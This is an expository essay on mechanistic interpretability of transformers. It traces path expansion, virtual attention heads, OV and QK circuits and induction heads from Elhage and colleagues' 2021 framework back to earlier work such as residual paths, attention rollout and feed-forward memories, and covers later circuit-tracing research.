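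Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8 on memorizing, 0.6 on sorting and 0.65 on the boundary task. Accuracy fell as the paths got longer, and the longest did little better than guessing. The path that skips every layer was useless, probably because it carries no information about other tokens. Dong and colleagues concluded that a transformer behaves like an ensemble of shallow networks, which Veit and colleagues had already said of ResNets.

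The theorem supports this only indirectly, because it describes a network without residual connections, where the tokens become alike and so make the attention patterns more uniform. Residual connections keep the tokens different, so the patterns along a long path need not become uniform. Multiplying many patterns together still tends to even out the result, but the argument for a doubly exponential rate no longer applies.

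The experiment is also limited because long paths could be useless alone and still correct the errors of short ones, much as layer 2 in the two-dimensional example adds nothing to the logit of "falls" but is needed to put "falls" first. A short path can also involve deep computation. In the formula, a path that enters only a head in layer 6 still uses that head's actual attention pattern, which depends on what the first five layers computed.

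### From tokens to logits in one layer

Elhage and colleagues extended each path to run from the input tokens to the output logits. Let t be a matrix with one row per position, in which a single 1 marks the token at that position. Let E be the embedding matrix and U the unembedding matrix. A transformer with no layers computes the logits as t E U. It can learn only which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

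One attention layer adds a term for each head:

logits = t E U + the sum over heads of P t (E M U).

The first term is the direct path. In each of the others, P determines which earlier tokens the head draws on, and E M U determines how those tokens affect the prediction. Elhage and colleagues call E M U the output-value circuit, or OV circuit. It has a row for every token the head might attend to and a column for every token that might come next. The query-key circuit, or QK circuit, is E Q Eᵀ, where Q combines the head's query and key matrices. It gives the attention score for every pair of tokens, ignoring position. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each circuit has about 2.5 billion entries, but its rank is at most the head dimension, typically 64.

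The two circuits together describe patterns of three tokens, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. In "keep … in mind", the QK circuit makes "in" attend to "keep", and the OV circuit makes "keep" raise the logit of "mind". If the same head also handles "keep … at bay", it must also raise the logits of the wrong completions in "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the OV circuit receives only "keep". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights of their one-layer models. The errors follow from the split between the circuits, so the expansion explains mistakes that would be baffling from the model's outputs alone.

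"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also estimated that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mainly copy, meaning that attending to a token makes that token more likely to come next. The paper counted a head as copying if its OV circuit had mostly positive eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. The paper treats this as strong evidence but not proof, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some of the tokens it receives.

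### Freezing the attention patterns

The formula is linear in t only if P is held fixed, and P depends on t through a softmax. To separate this dependence from the linear part, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model twice on the same text. The first run records every attention pattern. The second reuses those patterns instead of computing new ones, which makes the logits a linear function of the tokens.

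Freezing the attention patterns a model computes on a text doesn't change its output on that text. But if one then alters a token, the frozen model's output can differ from the original model's, because its heads still use the old patterns. The OV circuits describe the frozen model, and the QK circuits describe how the original model computes the patterns.

### Two layers and virtual attention heads

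With a second attention layer, the same multiplication gives four kinds of terms:

logits = t E U + Σ P₁ t (E M₁ U) + Σ P₂ t (E M₂ U) + Σ P₂P₁ t (E M₁M₂ U).

The last sum runs over every pair of one first-layer head and one second-layer head. If each layer has 12 heads, there is one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through two. Elhage and colleagues call each pair a virtual attention head, because it has its own attention pattern, P₂P₁, and its own OV matrix, M₁M₂.

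This is the decomposition of Dong and colleagues with an embedding and an unembedding attached, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge.

| | Dong and colleagues | Elhage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Term for a path through two heads | P₂P₁ X M₁M₂ | P₂P₁ t (E M₁M₂ U) |
| Ends of the path | Token vectors | Tokens and logits |
| Residual connection | Head 0, with identity matrices | A separate direct term |
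| Attention scores | An upper bound on how they differ between tokens | An expansion into paths of their own |
| Purpose | To prove that attention alone makes tokens alike | To read the weights of trained models |

Even the difference in the third row is a matter of taste. Elhage and colleagues mention that treating the residual connection as an "identity attention head" would simplify their equations, but they kept it separate because it has different properties from a real head.

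The pattern P₂P₁ also appears in attention rollout. In the three-token example used for rollout, suppose that each layer has just one head. Token 3's row of P₂P₁ is then

0.8 × (0.8, 0.2, 0) + 0.2 × (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) = (0.68, 0.20, 0.12).

The virtual head gives most of its weight to token 1, although the second head gives token 1 no weight. Abnar and Zuidema assign a quarter of the total to this path, so it supplies 0.17 of the 0.22 that rollout gives token 1.

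Rollout uses only the attention pattern, whereas the path expansion also keeps M₁M₂. If this product is zero, the virtual head moves nothing, and the 0.17 is an artefact. Rollout can also understate an effect, since a small attention weight can matter a lot if the matrices amplify what the head moves.

### How heads change each other's patterns

A head can also influence a later head's attention. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three kinds of composition, according to whether the later head's queries, keys or values use what the earlier head wrote. Only composition through values creates a virtual attention head. The other two change the later head's attention pattern P₂, which the expansion of the logits treats as given.

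Elhage and colleagues also expanded the attention scores. A second-layer score multiplies the state at one token by the state at another. With 12 heads in the first layer, each state is the sum of the token's embedding and 12 head outputs, which makes 13 terms. Each second-layer score is therefore a sum of 169 terms before the softmax.

One of these terms explains the most important behaviour they found, in which attention heads called induction heads continue repeated sequences. If "Dursley" appeared earlier and the model has just read "D", an induction head attends to the token after the earlier "D" and raises that token's logit. This requires a first-layer head to copy information about each token to the position after it. The induction head uses this information in its keys, so its query for "D" matches the position that follows an earlier "D". Induction heads even worked on repeated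 sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

### Measuring the importance of each order

Do the virtual heads matter? Each of them could be negligible while all 144 together were important. One can't simply switch them off, because they exist only in the expanded equation. Elhage and colleagues isolated them by running the model several times on the same text:

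1. Run the model normally and record the attention patterns.
2. Run it with those patterns, save each head's output, and add zero to the stream instead. The predictions now use only the direct path.
3. Run it with the same patterns, but have each head add the output saved in step 2, which it computed from the embeddings alone. This brings in the paths through one head. Save the heads' new outputs.
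4. Run it again, adding the outputs from step 3. This brings in the paths through two heads.

The drop in loss from one run to the next measures the contribution of each order of paths. In a deeper model, each additional order requires only one more run, although the number of paths grows exponentially.

In the small two-layer model, the second-order terms (the virtual heads) made little difference. Elhage and colleagues concluded that they should focus on the direct path and on individual heads, especially those in the second layer. But the layers also interact through the attention patterns, which are recorded from the full model. The first layer therefore still helps the induction heads attend to the right places, and the method counts their effect as first-order. The same caveat applies to the short paths of Dong and colleagues.

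Elhage and colleagues expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models. They had often seen heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, perhaps because two previous-token heads in sequence already do this. A model with 96 layers of 96 heads also has about 42 million virtual heads made from two heads in different layers, compared with 9,216 ordinary heads. Many of these virtual heads could do small jobs, such as tracking tense, that would waste a whole ordinary head. These arguments are about what virtual heads could do, and the two-layer result neither supports nor refutes them.

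### The corrected diagram

Elhage and colleagues had a second reason to set virtual heads aside. They measured composition between every first-layer and second-layer head, and their diagram of the results appeared to show only one significant kind, which was composition through keys with a single previous-token head. For values, they divided the Frobenius norm of M₁M₂ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) by the product of the norms of M₁ and M₂, then subtracted the result expected for random matrices.

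Chris Olah, who led the project, later published a correction explaining that the code for this diagram had a bug. To save time, the code reordered the matrices in a product. Reordering AB as BA leaves the trace and the nonzero eigenvalues unchanged, but it can change the Frobenius norm. For example, if A's only nonzero entry is a 1 in its top right corner and B's is a 1 in its bottom right corner, AB has norm 1 and BA is zero.

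The corrected diagram shows more composition. The link to the previous-token head remains, but two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The model was therefore not as simple as the paper had suggested. The repeated runs didn't use the faulty measure, so their result for virtual heads is unaffected.

### How far the linearity reaches

The expansion is exact only for a transformer that, unlike ordinary ones, has no feed-forward layers, no normalization that depends on the input, and fixed attention patterns.

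A feed-forward layer breaks the expansion at its hidden units. In a model with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer, the input to a unit with memory key k is

t E k + the sum over heads of P t (E M k),

which is the one-layer formula with k in place of the unembedding. The unit's effect on the logits is its activation times its memory value times U, which is linear again. One can thus trace paths up to a hidden unit and onwards from it, but not through it with a fixed matrix. With several feed-forward layers, the number of units to interpret along the way grows quickly.

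Normalization interferes less with the expansion. Batch normalization would not interfere at all, because it uses a fixed mean and variance after training, so one could fold it entirely into the neighbouring weights. Elhage and colleagues suggested training future models with it for this reason. One can also fold in layer normalization, except for a scaling factor that varies with the input. If one records this factor for a given text and freezes it along with the attention patterns, the expansion is exact for that text.

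In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) later extended the freezing to full language models. They fix the attention patterns and normalization factors for one prompt and replace the feed-forward layers with transcoder features. The direct effect of one feature on another is then a sum over all the linear paths between them, through attention heads and residual connections. When they made this replacement in an 18-layer model, its top prediction matched the original's on half of a set of test prompts. To study one prompt in detail, they add back what the features miss as error terms, so the output matches exactly. The match is guaranteed only for that prompt. They compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere. They use interventions to check that the original model responds as predicted.

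Freezing the attention patterns can also remove what one wants to explain. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentioned "Aunt Sally" and ended in "Aunt". With frozen patterns, the analysis showed only that the model said "Sally" because it had attended to "Sally". They therefore expanded the attention scores into pairs of features, as Elhage and colleagues had done with pairs of paths. Part of the score came from a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. When they suppressed this feature in the attention scores of the relevant heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. They also ran into the growth in the number of paths, and had to break an effect into one-layer steps to find out which heads carried it.

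### Is the residual stream linear?

John Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues in an undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, that interpretability researchers claim too much about this structure. He accepts that each layer adds a vector to the stream, but does not think this involves any linearity that gives "significant leverage".

Researchers can steer a model by adding a vector v to the state at a middle layer. The resulting change in the final state doesn't follow from v by a simple linear rule, because all the later layers receive a different input and respond nonlinearly. In the two-dimensional example, adding (0, −2) after layer 1 changes the final state by (−1, −1). Adding twice as much changes it by (−1, −3), not (−2, −2), because the hidden unit in layer 2 has already fallen to zero and can't fall further.

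Hewitt adds that describing the state as a sum of layer outputs doesn't help, because this is true even of a network without residual connections, where the state is 1 times the last layer's output plus 0 times each of the others. He also rejects the description of layers as reading linearly, since starting a complicated function with a matrix doesn't make it more linear. He objects to describing writes as linear because normalization follows the last matrix, but this objection doesn't apply to Pre-LN models such as GPT-3.

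The best reply relies on the restrictions that Elhage and colleagues placed on their analysis. In an attention-only model with frozen attention patterns and normalization factors, the final state is a linear function of the embeddings, and the expansion gives the matrix for every path. This shows more than that the state is a sum. A plain network's state is also a sum in the trivial sense Hewitt describes, but no fixed matrix connects layer 2 to layer 5, because the layers between them are nonlinear. In a transformer, the residual connection carries layer 2's output past those layers unchanged, so apart from the normalization factor, virtual weights connect the two layers even when the model has feed-forward layers.

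Virtual weights describe a direct effect, but Hewitt asks about the total effect, which includes how the layers in between respond. So the reply doesn't justify the logit lens or steering vectors, which he thinks researchers should judge by their results. Most of Elhage and colleagues' paper concerns attention-only models, but the passage where they wrote that the stream has "a deeply linear structure" is about transformers in general, including those with feed-forward layers. Hewitt's criticism of that sentence is fair, but it is much less fair as a criticism of the path expansion.

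Even an exact expansion can be hard to use. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) appeared in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the series that the 2021 framework paper opened. It uses path terms to study a trained one-layer transformer with a feed-forward layer but no normalization. Each logit is the sum of a direct path, an attention path and a feed-forward path. When the model had to complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", the direct path gave its highest score to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the feed-forward path to "ATION", but all three gave "E" a fairly high score.

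On the direct path, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Turner and colleagues attribute such weights to interference, which arises because the model has to fit many connections into a stream of only 256 dimensions. After replacing the feed-forward layer with transcoder features, they expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. Deleting the 70 per cent with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, but still left about 100 million. The size of a weight was a much worse guide to whether it could be deleted. A virtual weight thus gives the exact strength of the connection between two parts of the model, but one needs data to find out whether the model uses that connection.

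## What the 2021 paper took, recombined and left out

Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have discovered the algebra behind path expansion. They wrote that their mathematical observations, for the most part, "aren't in themselves novel". Where they knew of no paper that contained an observation, they assumed that some researchers who think hard about transformers already knew it. They saw their contribution as using this mathematics to work out what a model's weights compute.

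The disclaimer is too broad to settle where each idea came from. The paper's footnotes, related work section and long contributions statement contain more specific evidence.

### Reading algorithms from weights

The 2021 paper took its aim from research on vision. In 2020, Chris Olah and several colleagues began the Distill Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal *Distill* in which they tried to work out, from the weights of an image classifier called InceptionV1, which algorithms it had learned. In their introduction, quoted in a forum post titled *Transformer Circuits*, Anthropic's team asked whether one can reverse-engineer language models into understandable programs and continued, "Inspired by the Distill Circuits Thread, we're going to try."

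A weight in an image classifier is readable if one knows what the neurons at both ends respond to. Elhage and colleagues give the example of two curve-detecting neurons connected by 25 weights, one for each position in a 5 × 5 square. Arranged in that square, the weights show that one detector excites the other along the tangent of the curve. They would be much harder to understand as a list of numbers.

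The residual stream has no interpretable units for weights to connect, because its coordinates are arbitrary, and an attention-only model has no hidden units either. Path expansion solves this by extending every path to the vocabulary, so that a matrix such as E M U connects tokens to tokens. For the general problem of putting weights in context, the 2021 framework paper refers to *Visualizing Weights*, an article in the Distill series by Chelsea Voss and colleagues. Dong and colleagues had multiplied out the same heads nine months earlier, but they were proving that tokens become alike and had no reason to include the vocabulary. Much of the 2021 paper uses their kind of algebra for the vision project's purpose.

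The square of 25 weights has a counterpart too. In a transformer, the connection between an earlier set of vectors x and a later set y often has the form

y = x W₀ + P₁ x W₁ + P₂ x W₂ + …,

with one term for the residual connection and one for each attention head. If every head attends at a fixed distance, this is an ordinary convolution, and each head does the job of one position in the filter. A head that attends to the previous verb fits the same formula, although "previous verb" is not a fixed distance. For the exact equivalence, Elhage and colleagues credit a 2019 paper by Jean-Baptiste Cordonnier and colleagues. Two of its three authors, Cordonnier and Andreas Loukas, went on to write the theorem about attention with Yihe Dong.

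Other parts of the vision method did not carry over to transformers. Attention heads had no real equivalent in InceptionV1. Attention scores depend on two tokens at once. This was unusual, though Gabriel Goh and colleagues had already studied such two-way interactions in a model that links images to text.

The result is also harder to grasp than a picture of 25 weights. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to knowing what it means to query a large database, where the procedure is clear but nobody can hold all the entries in their head.

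### A debt to word embeddings

With tokens at both ends, the simplest path turns out to be a familiar object in natural language processing. A transformer with no layers scores each possible next token b after the current token a with the entry for that pair in E U. Training minimizes the error when

score(a, b) = log p(b | a) + a constant for a,

because the softmax cancels the constant and leaves the true probability. The model can only approximate this table. In most of the small models, 12 heads of 64 dimensions make a stream of 768. E and U then hold about 77 million numbers between them, about 3 per cent as many as the table has entries.

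In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues compare this to a 2014 observation by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg, who showed that many early methods for learning word vectors amount to factorizing a table of log-likelihoods. One of these methods was the skip-gram model, which learns a word's vector by predicting the words near it. In the version that Levy and Goldberg analysed, the dot product of a word's vector and a neighbour's vector approximates

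log p(b | a) − log p(b) − log k,

where k is the number of random words that training sets against each real neighbour. The main difference from the transformer's table is the correction for how common b is. (The skip-gram model also counts neighbours on either side, not just the next word.) The 2021 framework paper borrowed the name too, since "skip-trigram" is modelled on "skip-gram".

E U, the product of the embedding and unembedding matrices, has to predict the next token rather than recover the current one, so the unembedding should not simply undo the embedding. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which makes E U symmetric, so the direct path has to score "Obama" after "Barack" exactly as it scores "Barack" after "Obama". It also strongly favours repeating the current token. Later layers have to correct this, which may partly explain why the input token vanishes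 so early under the logit lens.

Levy and Goldberg are also a link between this older research and the work on feed-forward memories. Levy co-wrote the 2020 paper with Geva and colleagues, and Goldberg co-wrote its 2022 sequel.

### Mathematics the paper credits to others

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" credits LSTMs, highway networks and residual networks for the architecture of the residual stream. For the path expansion, it calls the work of Dong and colleagues the "most striking" earlier example and says that they derived the same structure. It doesn't say whether its authors learned the structure from them, and the dates don't settle the question. According to the contribution statement, the framework grew out of conversations "over the last year", roughly the whole of 2021, and Dong and colleagues' theorem appeared in March of that year.

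In a paper submitted in November 2020, Lu and colleagues treated a transformer as a set of paths before Dong and colleagues did. An early version was titled *Abstracting Influence Paths for Explaining (Contextualization of) BERT Models* (2020). The paper's abstract introduces patterns that stand for whole sets of paths through a network. But these paths carry gradients, which must be recomputed for every sentence. Dong and colleagues gave each path a product of weight matrices that stays the same for every text, and Elhage and colleagues needed such fixed products to read a model's weights.

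Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's designers, gets credit for notation. In *Talking-Heads Attention* (2020), he and his colleagues describe attention with einsums, a way of writing array multiplication that names the indices to sum over. A head's output at position i and entry b is

the sum over j and a of P[i, j] × X[j, a] × M[a, b].

The index j runs over tokens and a over the entries of a vector. P uses only j and M uses only a, so which tokens a head attends to is separate from what it moves. Elhage and colleagues express the same structure with tensor products. These let one combine two heads in sequence by multiplying the attention patterns together and, separately, the weight matrices, which gives the virtual attention head in one line.

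The remaining credit is for a way of visualizing attention. The interactive figures in the 2021 paper multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector at the source token, so a head that attends mostly to an uninformative token no longer looks active. Elhage and colleagues write that Kobayashi and colleagues "also recently introduced" this, which suggests that the two groups developed it independently. Kobayashi and colleagues use a slightly different measure. They measure length after applying the head's output matrix, which gives the length of what enters the residual stream. The length of the value vector doesn't account for any stretching or shrinking by that matrix.

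### Neurons that seemed to erase

According to the contribution statement, Nelson Elhage's evidence of neurons that manage memory in the stream informed the idea of the stream as a communication channel. These neurons write roughly the negative of what they read. That makes little sense if each layer just improves a guess, but it makes sense if space in the stream is scarce and something has to clear it.

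The small models in the 2021 paper have no feed-forward layers, so Elhage must have found these neurons in other models. The statement says this in general terms and adds that experiments on large models informed the framework. The channel idea therefore rests partly on observations that the paper mentions only briefly and calls hints.

The vocabulary of channels, bandwidth and memory management would come naturally to a programmer. Elhage later explained the architecture in *Transformers for software engineers* on the blog Made of Bugs, where he wrote that he had joined Anthropic's interpretability team about a year before. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber wrote about read and write operations in 1997, but the 2021 paper's footnote on LSTMs cites them for the construction of the stream, not for these terms.

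The statement also says that Catherine Olsson characterized dozens of neurons and heads, that Neel Nanda improved the group's understanding of how heads compose, and that Olah developed the foundational ideas and discovered induction heads. It warns that no one could fully separate these contributions. Nanda, like Elhage, was fairly new to the subject. He came to Anthropic after a degree at Cambridge and a series of research internships (Filan, 2023). A group like this could plausibly have worked out for itself some things already in print, though the statement doesn't say that it did.

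### A prediction or a channel?

The 2021 paper discusses the logit lens at more length than it does most other precursors, but disagrees with it about what to study. Elhage and colleagues accept that the logit lens post explores the same linear structure and that one can decode the stream at any layer. But they write that the stream "isn't actually the fundamental object to study". Because the stream is a sum of what many heads and neurons write, they prefer to multiply out the weights and see how each part connects to the logits. This lets them extend the same linear analysis further back into the model.

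Nostalgebraist saw the state at a token mainly as a prediction about the next token, which each layer improved, whereas Elhage and colleagues saw it mainly as a set of messages. Some of these concern the next token, and others are for later layers or for other positions that will attend to this one.

A small change to the two-dimensional example separates the two ideas. Give the stream a third coordinate that no unembedding vector responds to. Layer 1 now writes (0, 2, 1), and layer 2 reads only the third coordinate and writes (1, −1, 0) as before. The results with and without that coordinate are:

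| Point of reading | Logits: "rain", "falls", "stops" | Logits if one erases the third coordinate after layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | −1, 3, 4 | −1, 3, 4 |
| After layer 2 | 1, 3, 2 | −1, 3, 4 |

After layer 1, the logit lens gives the same reading with or without the third coordinate, but the model answers "falls" with it and "stops" without it. At that point, the third coordinate only carries information from layer 1 to layer 2 and is not part of a prediction. The virtual weight between the two layers shows this directly.

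Induction heads are a real example. They rely on an earlier head's record of the previous token. This record is useful mainly to the later head, so someone looking only for next-token predictions could easily miss it.

Both descriptions are right about the algebra, because they start from the same sum, but they differ in what a researcher examines. The lens shows the prediction one state would give on one text, including the combined effect of everything upstream. Virtual weights show what information could pass between two layers on any text, but not what actually does. The 2021 paper also uses predictions where useful, since an OV circuit ends in logits. It lists the decision not to investigate the stream directly as a reason for engaging little with "BERTology", the large literature that probes BERT's states for grammatical information.

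### What the paper's text does not discuss

The paper's running text omits three pieces of research that closely resemble the framework: Veit and colleagues' division of a residual network into paths, attention rollout, and Geva and colleagues' work on feed-forward memories.

The 2021 paper quite likely still cited the 2020 paper by Geva and colleagues and the one by Abnar and Zuidema in passing. The articles in the Transformer Circuits Thread share one bibliography file, which lists both. The file has entries as late as 2025, so either entry could belong to a later article. But it seems to follow the order in which the articles appeared, and both entries are near its start, among works that the 2021 paper discusses. The entry for Abnar and Zuidema is close to those for Kobayashi and colleagues and for the dispute over attention as explanation. The entry for Geva and colleagues is among tools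 for visualizing language models.

That opening stretch has no entry for Veit and colleagues. The omission is also weak evidence, because the logit lens has no entry there either, even though the paper discusses it by name.

A discussion of these works would have been useful, whether or not the 2021 paper cited them. Elhage and colleagues describe a one-layer attention-only model as an ensemble of a bigram model (which predicts from the current token alone) and several skip-trigram models. "Ensemble" is more accurate here than it was for residual networks, because each member has its own output and, with normalization left out, deleting one head removes only its term from the logits. This is not true of the paths Veit and colleagues described, because deleting a block changes the input to later blocks. Two-layer transformers have the same problem, since deleting the head that looks one token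 back would also disrupt the induction heads.

In a 2020 post called *attention flow*, Samira Abnar describes a model processing a sentence about "the key to the cabinets". In the first layer, the verb attends mostly to "key". In the third, the token used for the final decision attends mostly to the verb, so information about "key" can reach the decision through the verb. Elhage and colleagues would call this composition through values, and rollout is fairly well suited to it.

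Rollout suits an induction head badly. Suppose that each layer has one head, the first attending entirely to the previous token. The text contains "Dursley" and later another "D", and the second head attends from this "D" to the token after the earlier one. Rollout then gives a quarter of the credit to each of four tokens:

| Token | Path in rollout | Role in the simplest induction head |
|---|---|---|
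| Earlier "D" | Through both heads | Tells the second head where to look |
| Token after the earlier "D" | Through the second head | Supplies the prediction |
| Token just before the latest "D" | Through the first head | None |
| Latest "D" | Through neither head | Supplies the query |

The equal shares hide the tokens' different roles. Rollout treats the earlier "D" as content that travels to the output, although that token mainly affects an attention pattern. Elhage and colleagues present their three kinds of composition as a typology of the ways attention patterns can mislead, and only one, composition through values, multiplies attention patterns together.

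The 2021 paper makes a similar point about gradients. When an induction head attends confidently, its softmax is nearly flat there, so small changes to the key barely change its output. A gradient would then assign little importance to the earlier "D", even though the head could not have found its target without it. Lu and colleagues' method would partly avoid this problem because it averages over a set of inputs, and the softmax is unlikely to be flat at all of them.

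### Components and their histories

The table gives the early history of each part of the view. "Named" means that the running text of the 2021 framework paper mentions the work, whether or not the reference list includes it.

| Component | Early statement | Named in 2021? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A running total | Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), over time; He and colleagues (2016), as an exact sum over layers | LSTMs and residual networks, yes | The sum became a tool for interpretation |
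| Linear reads from the total | Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2015) | No | Combined with linear writes to give virtual weights |
| A sum over paths | Veit and colleagues (2016) | No | Paths run through heads, from tokens to logits |
| Paths through attention heads | Lu and colleagues (2020), with gradients; Dong and colleagues (2021), with matrices | Only Dong and colleagues | The purpose became reading weights |
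| Products of attention patterns | Abnar and Zuidema (2020) | No | A separate product for each pair of heads, along with what they move |
| Attention scaled by vector length | Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) | Yes | Length measured before the output matrix |
| Separate operations on positions and vectors | Shazeer and colleagues (2020) | Yes | Used to separate where heads look from what they move |
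| Decoding inside the model | Kao and colleagues (2020); nostalgebraist (2020) | Only the logit lens | Applied to weights instead of states |
| A hidden unit's effect on the logits | Geva and colleagues (2020) | No | A formula, without a study of examples |
| A factorized table of word pairs | Levy and Goldberg (2014) | Yes | Became one path among many |
| Reading algorithms from weights | Distill Circuits (2020) | Yes | Tokens took the place of neurons at the ends |
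| A channel with limited bandwidth | Partly Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), who wrote of reads and writes | LSTMs, but not for this idea | Subspaces, scarce memory and messages between any two layers |

The early statements in the table are not always the first, and some rows group ideas that differ greatly. For example, Sukhbaatar and colleagues had linear reads in a three-hop network but did not use them to interpret anything.

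### Joining attention to the feed-forward layers

Much of the difference between Elhage and colleagues' work and that of Geva and colleagues comes from Elhage and colleagues' focus on attention-only models. Geva and colleagues studied feed-forward layers partly because these layers hold most of a transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues called leaving them out a major weakness. They estimated that studying attention alone would allow one to understand less than a third of the parameters, because many attention heads interact with feed-forward layers.

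Elhage and colleagues had some success with a group of neurons about 5 per cent of the way through a model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. This fits the finding of Geva and colleagues that memory keys in lower layers tend to match shallow patterns. But elsewhere Elhage and colleagues found it hard to form hypotheses about what neurons do. They had a harder task than the annotators in 2020, because a reverse engineer needs to know how a neuron behaves on all inputs, not just on the few that activate it most.

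An attention-only model has no memory keys or memory values, so the 2020 results did not apply to it. In the appendix of the 2021 paper, however, Elhage and colleagues find a neuron's effect on the logits by multiplying its output weights by the unembedding, the same calculation Geva and colleagues used to decode a memory value. According to the appendix, this works best in the last feed-forward layer, because no later layer can process that layer's output.

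That remark suggests another reason why memory values in lower layers predicted the next word so poorly in 2020. Geva and colleagues suspected a mismatch with the unembedding, but if the stream is a channel, it may also be that many of these values carry information for later layers. Testing this would require multiplying the values by later memory keys, which neither group reported doing.

In February 2023, Olah added a summary of later research to the 2021 paper and again named feed-forward layers as the paper's biggest weakness. He and his colleagues had suspected that the cause was superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions and so spreads them over shared neurons. The summary cites evidence from Black and colleagues that typical neurons are polysemantic. It also mentions a neuron that Miller and Neo connected to the word "an". In Geva and colleagues' terms,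 this neuron has a memory value that promotes one token. The summary doesn't mention Geva and colleagues, but it covers only a few lines of work.

By then, Guy Dar, Mor Geva and two colleagues had combined the two approaches in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022). They expressed feed-forward weights and the matrix products inside attention heads in terms of the vocabulary, for every layer. This extends the memory reading to attention, and extends something like the OV and QK circuits to full language models. It also assumes that all layers use roughly the same space as the embeddings, the same assumption that makes the logit lens fail in some models. Dar and colleagues found evidence suggesting that the assumption is at least partly right when they translated the weights of a trained classifier into another model through the shared vocabulary, and the result worked as a classifier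 without further training.

The 2024 primer by Ferrando and colleagues put these methods in one notation. Course notes from the Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, say it formalizes many ideas from Geva's work and the 2021 framework paper. The primer separates methods that locate the inputs or components behind a prediction, such as rollout, from those that decode what a state contains, such as the logit lens. The sum of layer outputs is used for both purposes.

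Also in 2024, Willem Zuidema, who had proposed rollout with Abnar, taught a tutorial called *Transformer-specific Interpretability* with four colleagues at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. They covered ways to measure how tokens mix and to find the part of a model responsible for a task.
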